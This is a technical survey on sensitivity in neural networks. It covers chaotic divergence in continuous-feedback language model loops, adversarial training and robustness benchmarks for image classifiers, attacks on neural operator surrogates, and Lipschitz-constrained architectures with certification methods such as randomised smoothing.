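In ordinary text generation, a language model picks one token at each step and feeds it back as input, so small differences have no effect on that input unless they change the pick. Some recent methods skip the pick and feed back a continuous vector, which can carry small differences forward. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies the effects in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

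A language model represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. Jones feeds back into the model the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the previous one, so the loop is a recurrent network whose state is a single vector. Jones varies the temperature $T$, and a higher $T$ spreads the probabilities more evenly across tokens. In some runs he also adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state.

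The derivative of one trip round the loop is a product,

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma\,J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the transformer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings under the model's own probabilities. $\Sigma$ measures how much the average moves when probability shifts from one token to another. With two candidate tokens of probability $q$ and $1-q$, it is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.01 when one token has 99%. The loop therefore amplifies small differences most where tokens compete.

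At very low temperatures one token usually dominates, and the loop settles into repeating text. At very high temperatures every difference shrinks, and the loop always ends at the same fixed point. Chaos appears at temperatures in between. In four long runs without the added vector, Jones found it between about 0.6 and 1.9, mixed with ranges in which the text repeats. The worst-case proof that chaos is impossible applies only above a temperature of at least 2,700.

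Multiplying the largest gains of successive steps overstates growth in recurrent networks, as it does in layered ones. In one set of chaotic runs, small changes grew by a median factor of 1.35 per step (a rate of 0.30), while the bound from the largest gain of each step was a factor of about 20 (a rate of 2.98).

The main experiment used rounding errors as the small differences. A graphics processor handles several requests together, and grouping them differently can change the order of its additions, which changes the rounding. Jones ran loops of the 0.5-billion-parameter model twice from the same starting point in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the grouping. The two copies separated by more than 1% in 190 of 192 chaotic runs, at about the time predicted from their Lyapunov exponents. They stayed within 1% of each other for all 1,500 steps in 182 of 192 periodic runs. Near the end, the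 most probable tokens differed between the copies in 173 of the chaotic runs and 7 of the periodic ones.

At the median growth rate of 0.30, a difference of $10^{-15}$ takes about 100 steps to reach 1%. When Jones kept the shapes of the matrices fixed, the two copies matched to the last bit in every run, so the grouping caused the differences. The pattern also held in larger models. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all 24 chaotic runs separated and none of the 24 periodic ones did. With 16-bit numbers, which are common in practice, most periodic runs also separated within a step or two.

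Jones also tested whether these differences affect a model's answers, using Soft Thinking, a method in which a model reasons by feeding back such averages. He gave a 7-billion-parameter model 256 school mathematics problems in groups of 16 and then in groups of 8. Changing the group size changed 21% of the answers, compared with 2.3% when the same model reasoned in ordinary text and always chose the most probable token. The averaging is probably not the main cause, because feeding back only the most probable token within the same procedure changed 17.6%. That procedure also solved only 22% to 30% of the problems, compared with 89% for ordinary reasoning.

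Three models trained to reason solved 74% to 90% of the problems, but changing the grouping also altered 14.5% to 28.9% of their answers with blended feedback and 10.2% to 21.5% with ordinary sampled tokens. Nearly all the changed answers came from problems where the model hit its length limit. When it finished within the limit under both groupings, 3 of 480 answers changed with blended feedback and none of 477 with ordinary sampled tokens. Accuracy was 7.1 points lower on multiplication problems whose prompts made the simplified loop chaotic, but the gap vanished once Jones accounted for how hard the problems were.

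## Architecture or training: what decides how sensitive a finished network is

Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in sensitivity because training gives them different weights. In the main test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, an attacker may change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. After ordinary training, a WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, widening factor 10) classifies 94.8% of clean images correctly, but none under attack. After the best training method listed for it, the same architecture classifies 67.7% correctly under attack.

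Researchers disagree about where this sensitivity comes from. One explanation is the architecture, whose parts can amplify or damp a change in the input as it passes through. Another is the data, which may contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. A third is size, since a network may have too few parameters to fit its training data smoothly. All three can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when we train the same network differently.

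### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on clean inputs. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbed version of each input:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\varepsilon$ for the largest perturbation allowed. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a short search. Each step of the search calculates how the loss depends on each pixel value, moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. After about ten steps, training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. The search makes training take about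 ten times as much computation, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025).

A common variant, TRADES, keeps the clean image in the loss and adds a penalty for any change in the prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image and KL is the KL divergence. The penalty is zero if the perturbation leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so $\beta$ sets how much the training sacrifices accuracy on clean images to reduce sensitivity.

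On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with the method from the 2018 paper that established adversarial training has 44.0% accuracy under attack. Better training methods have since raised that architecture's accuracy to 58.0% without extra images. Extra images have helped by a similar amount. One method reached 57.1% with a WideResNet-34-10 and no extra data, but 67.7% with the slightly smaller WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million computer-generated images.

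The best network on the CIFAR-10 list, a WideResNet-94-16, classifies 73.7% of images correctly under attack and 93.7% of clean images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best figures are 42.7% and 75.2%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list, all published between 2018 and 2024, so the record dates from 2024 or earlier.

These accuracies were measured under attack, and a better attack could lower them. Only a proved bound on the network's gain can rule that out.

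### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial vulnerability to the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the pictured object looks. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

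$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so a network learns non-robust features along with robust ones.

For example, suppose feature A averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. B separates the classes better even though its values are much smaller, so the most accurate linear classifier gives B 40 times the weight of A. That classifier is right on 98.7% of clean inputs. But a perturbation of length 0.2 can move B from one class's average to the other's, and the worst perturbation of that length reduces accuracy to 9%. A classifier that uses only A is right on 84% of clean inputs and 79% under the worst perturbation of that length.

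For two classes with bell-curve distributions like these, Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training shifts a classifier in this direction, and further as $\varepsilon$ grows. The classifier becomes less sensitive but loses some useful information.

Their experiments test whether real images contain such features. In the first, they built a new CIFAR-10 training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. For each image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until that network's last hidden layer responded to both images in the same way. A new network given only ordinary training on the altered images did well on the normal test set, both clean and under attack. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate on clean test images but had almost no robustness to attack.

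The other experiment added a small perturbation to each image that made an ordinary network choose a random wrong class, then relabelled the image to match. A person would see a dog labelled "cat". A fresh network trained only on such images still classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When the wrong classes were instead assigned by a fixed rule, so that the visible object always predicted the same wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the classes.

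On this account, an adversarial perturbation made for one network often fools another because different networks trained on similar data learn many of the same non-robust features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with the fixed wrong labels, the architectures that learned most from them were also the ones that attacks made for the original ResNet-50 fooled most often.

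Non-robust features cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples, because Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that contain no useful features and do not transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues cite this work, along with Goh's finding that robust features leaking into the perturbed images can account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that their definition of usefulness considers only networks trained to predict labels. It argues that a truly useful feature should also help under other ways of learning, and that non-robust features fail this test.

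Ilyas and colleagues say that vulnerability does not come from a specific kind of model. But the five architectures in their transfer experiment differed in how well they learned non-robust features, so architecture can still play a role. Normalisation layers also reduce robustness, possibly by affecting how well a network learns these features, as Benz and colleagues argued.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

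A model can usually fit $n$ training examples exactly if it has about $n$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

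The argument uses isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions, including the bell curve. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has nearly the same value at almost all inputs, typically deviating by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$. If the labels contain random noise, a function that fits the noise must vary in step with $n$ random numbers. The chance that any one function with constant $L$ does so is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, leaving out constants. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, as long as its weights are not enormous and small changes to them change the function only slightly. One of these functions is likely to fit the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which gives the law that $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

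For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. The formula gives about 2 for a WideResNet-28-10, which has about 36 million parameters, and 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters. The absolute values are meaningless because the formula has an unknown constant factor, but their ratio shows how much less sensitive a larger network could be.

The law sets only a lower limit on a network's Lipschitz constant, so large networks can be smooth but don't have to be. In Abuduweili and Liu's MNIST classifiers, for example, making the networks four times wider cut that limit by about half but barely lowered the estimated Lipschitz constant.

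The law also depends heavily on isoperimetry, and it is unclear how well photographs satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that, for general data, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough for a smooth fit. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives a lower limit of order $n^{1/d}$ for arbitrary data in a bounded region. For CIFAR-10 that is 1.004, which is practically no constraint.

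The law applies only to models that fit some of the noise in their training labels, which makes it a poor guide to the most robust networks. With 100 million generated images, $nd$ is more than 1,000 times the number of parameters in a WideResNet-70-16, so the formula would require a much steeper function than it does with 50,000 images. But networks trained on the generated images are more robust in practice, probably because they don't fit every label.

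In practice, larger networks are more accurate under attack. One training method that used 100 million generated images reached 58.5% accuracy with a small 18-layer ResNet, 63.4% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% with a WideResNet-70-16. The benefit can be smaller without extra images, as with another method on RobustBench that gained only 1.4 points when the network grew from a WideResNet-34-10 to a WideResNet-70-16.

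### Attention against convolution

Early studies reported that vision transformers resisted attacks much better than convolutional networks did. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, pointed out that the networks in those comparisons differed in size, training data and training method. They trained a transformer (DeiT-S) and a ResNet-50 of similar size with the same set-up, and the transformer was no more robust to attack. When they trained the ResNet-50 with the transformer's recipe, which included a different optimiser and heavier random alteration of the training images, it did about as well as the transformer against perturbations spread over the whole image and against attacks confined to a patch.

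Transformers kept an advantage on corrupted and unusual photographs, which Bai and colleagues attributed to attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes this explanation. It presents convolutional networks without attention that matched or beat transformers on such images by borrowing other parts of the transformer design. These networks cut the image into patches, use larger filters and have fewer activation and normalisation layers.

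Adversarial training may also change what attention does. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer with one attention layer. In each input, one patch carries a class signal of length $\|\mu\|$ and the other patches carry only noise. If the perturbation allowed per patch is below about $\|\mu\|$ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's size, the network learns much as it would without attacks. For larger perturbations, up to about $\|\mu\|$, the attack cancels the difference between signal and noise in the attention scores. The attention weights then stay almost equal throughout training, and the transformer acts as a linear model. It can still learn to classify well under attack, but it learns more slowly and only succeeds when the signal is strong enough. Because nearly equal weights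 cannot switch abruptly between tokens, training in this setting removes the mechanism that gives attention its steepest gains.

### A benchmark of 40 pretrained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers a wider range of designs. It starts with 40 pretrained networks, already trained on large image collections, from 19 convolutional, attention-based and hybrid architectures. It trains each network further on six small data sets, five of everyday photographs and one of satellite images, using both standard adversarial training and TRADES with three training schedules, for 1,440 combinations. It tests each combination on clean images, three kinds of attack and a set of common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, for a total of 7,200 measurements.

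The best combination was ConvNeXt-base, a modern convolutional network, pretrained with labels on a large version of ImageNet and then trained with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all the data sets and tests. Two versions of CoAtNet-2, a large hybrid network, came next with 63% and 62%. A convolutional network was best on every data set, although among small networks the hybrids did best.

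The training schedule mattered more than the choice between these designs. The 66% came from 50 passes through the data with all the weights free to change. The best average was about 41% with five passes, and about 43% with 50 passes that changed only the final layer. Under each of these restricted schedules, the top three networks had already gone through adversarial training during pretraining, but under the full schedule the best such network ranked ninth. TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid networks more than standard adversarial training did, while the two methods worked about equally well for attention-based networks.

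The ranking may not hold outside this setting. The data sets are small, the networks have between 5 and 90 million parameters, and attention-based networks may do better at larger sizes. The pretrained networks were also pretrained in different ways, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of architecture. Each design got a fixed computing budget for tuning, which favours designs that train quickly.

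### How much each factor changes accuracy under attack

Some published results allow comparisons in which one factor changes while the others stay roughly fixed. The CIFAR-10 results in the table come from RobustBench, and the ImageNet results come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which tested published networks on 1,000 images with changes of up to 4 brightness steps per value.

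| What differs | What stays the same | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training method and extra images | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0% to 67.7% |
| Training method | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10, no extra images | 44.0% to 58.0% |
| Size | One training method, CIFAR-10, 100 million generated images | 58.5% to 66.1% |
| Redesigned residual blocks | WideResNet-70-16 layout, CIFAR-10, 50 million generated images | 70.7% to 71.1% |
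| Training | Swin-B transformer, ImageNet | 38.8% to 53.1% |
| Size | XCiT transformers from one study, ImageNet | 43.1% to 49.6% |
| Transformer or convolutional network | Two small networks from one study, ImageNet | 49.5% to 50.1% |

Training accounts for the largest differences, followed by size. The type of layer makes almost no difference in these comparisons, and the gap in the last row is six images out of 1,000. However, people rarely submit poor architectures to a leaderboard, and most of the CIFAR-10 entries are WideResNets, so the table cannot show how much worse a poor architecture would do.

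Architecture affects a finished network's sensitivity more when training does not aim at robustness, as in Galloway and colleagues' comparison of networks with and without batch normalisation and in Kent's depth experiment.

Some architectural changes only make a network harder to attack with standard methods. One RobustBench entry took an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16, which had 66.6% accuracy under attack, and added a block designed to make small disturbances die out. The new network's accuracy was 71.3% under the standard attack, but it fell to 64.2%, below the original network's, when the attackers also tried perturbations made for the original network.

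### Four networks with the same accuracy and different weaknesses

Networks with similar accuracy under attack can still fail in different ways. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with neural operators, networks that replace slow physics simulations. The networks in the study predict the flow through a heat exchanger of a kind considered for advanced nuclear reactors. The input is 102 numbers, giving the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points. The output is the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points.

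The four architectures were trained the same way and had nearly the same error on clean inputs, 1.3% to 1.5%. The attack, which needed no access to the networks' internals, searched for the most damaging way to replace a few inputs with values within one standard deviation of each input's average. In the worst cases, it changed the output by 37% to 63%, depending on the architecture.

The paper's abstract attributes these figures to changes in fewer than 1% of the inputs, which would be one number out of 102. Its detailed results do not support that for the larger figures, because attacks on a single input changed a network's output by more than 30% in some cases but never by more than 40%.

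To describe how sensitivity is spread over the inputs, Roy and colleagues take the length $s_i$ of each column of the Jacobian, which is the gain for a small change in input $i$ alone, and calculate

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 if one input carries all the sensitivity and 102 if all 102 inputs matter equally. The table shows $d_{\text{eff}}$ and the percentage of 310 test cases in which the attack changed the output by more than 30%.

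| Network | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | 1 input changed | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 29.6 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 |
| NOMAD | 31 | 8.6 | 22.6 | 62.3 |
| MIMONet | 32 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 36.1 |

POD-DeepONet was the easiest to disturb by changing one input, but changing more inputs added little error, because nearly all its sensitivity is to one input. It also builds every output from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong the result can be. S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat values in order with a GRU, and attacks on it concentrated on the last few values, which have the most influence on the GRU's final state. NOMAD and MIMONet spread their sensitivity over about a third of the inputs, so an attacker has to change many of them.

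Roy and colleagues also attribute POD-DeepONet's resistance to its low sensitivity, since its average $s_i$ is 0.0003, compared with 0.0023 for MIMONet. But that average is low because almost all of POD-DeepONet's inputs have almost no effect. The square root of the sum of the $s_i^2$, calculated from the published averages, is between 0.03 and 0.04 for all four networks. Their total sensitivity to small changes is therefore about the same, and the architectures differ mainly in how that sensitivity is distributed across the inputs and how they respond to large changes.

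Perturbations made for one of these networks rarely worked on another. Those that changed S-DeepONet's output by more than 30% did the same to other networks in only 2% to 6% of cases, and the highest rate for any pair was 36%. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between image classifiers to shared features. These low rates suggest that much of the weakness comes from the architecture, although the evidence covers only one physical system.

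The size of the changes is harder to interpret because Roy and colleagues compare the network's prediction for the altered input with its prediction for the original input, not with the true flow for the altered input. For example, the attack may raise the incoming speed from 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second. Pressure losses grow roughly with the square of the speed, so the true pressure could rise by about a quarter. Part of the measured change may therefore be correct.

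### Changing the architecture and the training data together

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) avoids that problem by solving the equation again for each perturbed input and measuring the network's error against the new solution. It also varies the architecture and the training data separately. The task is simpler, a one-dimensional equation for fluid motion (Burgers' equation) with 64 input values. Every network trains on data from 600 simulations, and the perturbations are smooth bumps added to the input.

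The architectural change puts a small network in front of the original one. It compresses the 64 input values into 32 numbers and expands them again, which filters out some of the perturbation, then blends the result with the original input. The training data changes through a repeated search for perturbations that cause large errors. The simulator computes the true solution for inputs like these, and they go into the training set. Ordinary adversarial training instead teaches a network to keep its answer the same.

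| Architecture | Training data | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Smooth inputs | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| With filter | Smooth inputs | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Standard | Targeted at weaknesses | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| With filter | Targeted at weaknesses | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The filter alone cut the error under attack by a factor of 4.6, and the targeted data alone cut it by a factor of 7. Together they cut it by a factor of 15, less than the 32 expected if the two effects were independent, so they partly fix the same weakness. With the targeted data, adding the filter still halved the error. Adding random bumps to the training data, without searching for weaknesses, lowered the error under attack only to 4.53%. On this problem, the filter therefore helped more than a simple change to the data but less than a carefully chosen one.

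## Networks built to limit amplification

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive, but it does not guarantee a limit on the sensitivity that remains. Another approach limits the gain of every layer before training starts. If each layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning it never enlarges the difference between two inputs, the whole network is too. The certified radius at any input can then be computed from the margin with a single run of the network.

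A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a classifier more robust, because rescaling the classifier's scores changes the constant and the margins by the same factor. Designers therefore need a bound close to the network's true gain and training that produces large margins relative to that bound.

### Spectral normalisation and orthogonal layers

The simplest way to make a linear layer 1-Lipschitz is spectral normalisation, which divides the weight matrix $W$ by its spectral norm $\|W\|$. Power iteration estimates this norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector, initially random, by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, and rescaling it to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, so the length of its image under $W$ approaches $\|W\|$.

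Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value shrinks every direction, including those that needed no correction. A matrix with singular values 4 and 1 ends up with 1 and 0.25, and ten such layers in a row can reduce a difference in the weaker direction to about a millionth of its size. The network then loses information, and its true gain may be far below the upper bound.

An orthogonal matrix, one with $W^\top W = I$, avoids this because all its singular values are 1. Ordinary gradient steps would soon spoil the property, so the layer has to restore it. One construction uses an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. Training adjusts an unconstrained square matrix $\theta$, and the layer does the following each time it runs:

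1. Divide $\theta$ by its spectral norm and call the result $W$.
2. Replace $W$ with $W\big(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - W^\top W)\big)$, and repeat this step several times.
3. Output $Wx + b$.
4. During training, compute the gradient of the loss through all these steps and use it to update $\theta$.

Each repetition of step 2 turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$, which increases any value between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.5, the first four repetitions give 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999, and the fifth gives a value within about a millionth of 1. After training, the computer can store $W$, so the layer takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

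Other methods add a penalty to the loss that grows as $W$ departs from orthogonality. This keeps $W$ close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee orthogonality. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on the penalty alone, with the right step size, is one round of step 2, so the penalty amounts to the same algorithm stopped early. The Cayley transform, $W = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ with $A = \theta - \theta^\top$, gives an exactly orthogonal matrix without iteration. According to Luo and colleagues, it cannot produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 among their eigenvalues, such as a half-turn in the plane.

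In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) drop the unconstrained matrix and update $W$ itself by multiplying it by a small rotation, $\exp(A)$, where $A^\top = -A$. Computing the exponential exactly is slow. Because training steps are small in large networks, $I + A + A^2/2$ is nearly as good, and it departs from orthogonality by only $A^4/4$. They use this shortcut only when the size of $A$ is at most 0.05, which keeps the error below two millionths. Errors still add up, so once per pass through the data they replace $W$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

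Convolutions are harder to constrain, because changing a small filter's weights to make it orthogonal usually produces a filter as large as the image. Several methods therefore constrain the block of weights for each spatial frequency separately, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, even after training. Hu and colleagues avoid convolution, arguing that a filter acting on a single channel can preserve length only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so that it merely shifts the image.

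The one-dimensional case shows why a single filter that preserves lengths can have only one nonzero weight if it is small compared with the image. Two images with one bright pixel each, in different places, have a dot product of zero. A linear map that preserves lengths also preserves dot products, so the filtered images must have a dot product of zero too. But if the filter had two or more nonzero weights, the pixels could be spaced so that the filtered images overlapped in a single place. Their dot product would then be proportional to the product of the filter's first and last nonzero weights, which is not zero. Hu and colleagues state the result for filters of any size, but it fails for the weights ½, ½, ½, −½ on a row of four pixels that wraps around at the ends.

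Their layers mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shift a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth in each direction) and undo the mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images drops from 85.0% to 62.2%, since information can no longer move across the image. Constraining convolutions also takes less computation than it used to. The software library *Orthogonium* (2026) provides orthogonal convolutions that run about 10% slower than ordinary ones on ImageNet.

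### Why ReLU loses expressive power

Orthogonal weights preserve the length of a difference, but ReLU then removes the part that falls on inactive units. The absolute value, $|x|$, shows the cost. It is 1-Lipschitz, and an ordinary ReLU network can compute it as

$$|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x).$$

A two-layer ReLU network can compute $|x|$ with weights 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. Both layers have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$. Dividing each by $\sqrt{2}$ makes the network 1-Lipschitz, but it then computes $|x|/2$. No other weights with spectral norm at most 1 give $|x|$. The slope of $|x|$ has magnitude 1 on both sides of zero, so every layer would have to preserve the gradient's norm, and ReLU does this only where it acts as the identity. Brau and colleagues credit Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) with the general result that norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent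 the absolute value while preserving the gradient's norm.

The same three researchers proposed GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group in descending order. Sorting only reorders the values, so the gradient keeps its length. A two-layer network with GroupSort can compute $|x|$ exactly. The first layer, with weights $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)/\sqrt{2}$. Sorting gives $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt{2}$, and a second layer with the same weights outputs $|x|$.

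GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The proof applies when perturbations are measured by the largest change in any one input value, and it does not carry over directly to Euclidean length. Hu and colleagues use a simpler, related activation, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of a layer's units and leaves the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.6 points more accurate than sorting units in pairs.

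### Stability from differential equations

ReLU also works under the constraint if the layer has a suitable skip connection. The idea comes from differential equations. A residual block that computes $x + h\,g(x)$ takes one small time step of size $h$ along the solution of $dx/dt = g(x)$. If nearby solutions of the equation move closer together over time, a network that follows the equation closely enough won't amplify differences between inputs.

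*NAIS-Net* (2018) was an early design of this kind. Its blocks repeat a step of the form

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,\tanh(Ax_k + Bu + c),$$

where $u$ is the input to the block and a constraint on $A$ makes the system stable. Feeding $u$ into every step is essential, because a stable system without it would forget its input. With one unit, $A = -1$ and $h = 0.5$, each step multiplies a small difference in $x$ by a factor between 0.5 and 1, so the effect of the starting value fades. The state settles where the expression inside tanh is zero, at $x = Bu + c$. A change in $u$ therefore changes the final state by $B$ times as much, however many steps the block takes.

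Later designs replaced the general equation with gradient descent on a convex function. Their layers compute

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

The residual layer $x - 2W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)/\|W\|^2$, where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm of $W$, cannot amplify a small change in its input. Its Jacobian is $I - 2W^\top D W/\|W\|^2$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for the others. The eigenvalues of $W^\top D W$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, its largest gain is at most 1 for any nonzero $W$, and a chain of such layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

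With one unit, $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $x - 2\max(0,x) = -|x|$, which a plain ReLU network cannot represent under the constraint. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. Brau and colleagues say it is still unknown whether this extends to several outputs, as a classifier needs.

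### Computing the constant of an existing network

For a network built without such constraints, the Lipschitz constant has to be calculated after training, and the exact value is usually infeasible to compute. Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, and each combination gives the network a different Jacobian. A network with only 100 units has up to $2^{100}$ combinations, about $10^{30}$, and the calculation also has to find out which of them an input can produce. Virmaux and Scaman proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also provide fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast solution.

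Upper bounds on amplification are easier to compute, and the crudest is the product of the layers' norms. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) describes ways to improve on it. LipSDP uses the fact that an activation function's slope stays within a fixed range, and finds a bound by solving an optimisation problem over matrices. It is accurate but too slow for large networks.

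A cheaper method, LipLT, splits the activation function into a linear part and a remainder. ReLU has slopes between 0 and 1, so it equals $z/2$ plus a remainder with slopes between −½ and ½. For a residual layer $Hx + G\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, the simple bound is $\|H\| + \|G\|\|W\|$, and the split gives

$$\big\|H + \tfrac{1}{2}GW\big\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|G\|\|W\|,$$

which is never larger. Take the layer $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where $H$ and $W$ are the identity and $G$ is minus the identity. The simple bound is 2 and the improved one is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, the exact value. For a chain of fifty such layers, the bound falls from $2^{50}$ to 1.

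A certificate at one input only requires a bound on the gain between that input and other points. Entesari and colleagues define the anchored Lipschitz constant as the largest such gain. For tanh at $x = 2$, it is below 0.582, while the global constant, which covers every pair of points, is 1.

They also use curvature, the rate at which the gradient can change. Suppose the winner's lead over a rival is $m$, the gradient of that lead has length $g$, and the gradient changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance. The lead cannot reach zero within a distance of

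$$\frac{-g + \sqrt{g^2 + 2cm}}{c}.$$

With $m = 1$, $g = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the certified radius is 0.83. If the lead can change at a rate of 2 elsewhere, the Lipschitz constant alone would certify a radius of only 0.5. The method needs smooth activation functions, and it certifies a larger radius than the Lipschitz constant does only when the curvature is low enough.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier without any information about its layers. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and picks the class that wins most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning class under this noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The decision stays the same for any perturbation shorter than

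$$\frac{s}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left.

Suppose there are two classes and one gets 90% of the votes. Of all the classifiers that could produce this vote, the one whose vote changes fastest as the input moves has a straight boundary at a distance of $1.28s$ from the input. For any of these classifiers, the input must therefore move at least $1.28s$ before the vote is tied. With $s = 0.5$, the radius is 0.64.

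Smoothing thus enforces a Lipschitz constraint by averaging. Brau and colleagues note that $\Phi^{-1}$ of each class's probability can change by at most $1/s$ times the length of the input change, even if the underlying network has no finite Lipschitz constant. Smoothing therefore also works for transformers. But the network has to recognise images under heavy noise, since a standard deviation of $s = 0.5$ is about 127 of the 255 brightness steps. Newer versions first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise.

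The guarantee also depends on the number of noisy copies sampled. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, and we accept a 0.1% chance of error, we can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about $3.2s$. Hu and colleagues report that certifying a single image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, so most studies test no more than 1,000 images.

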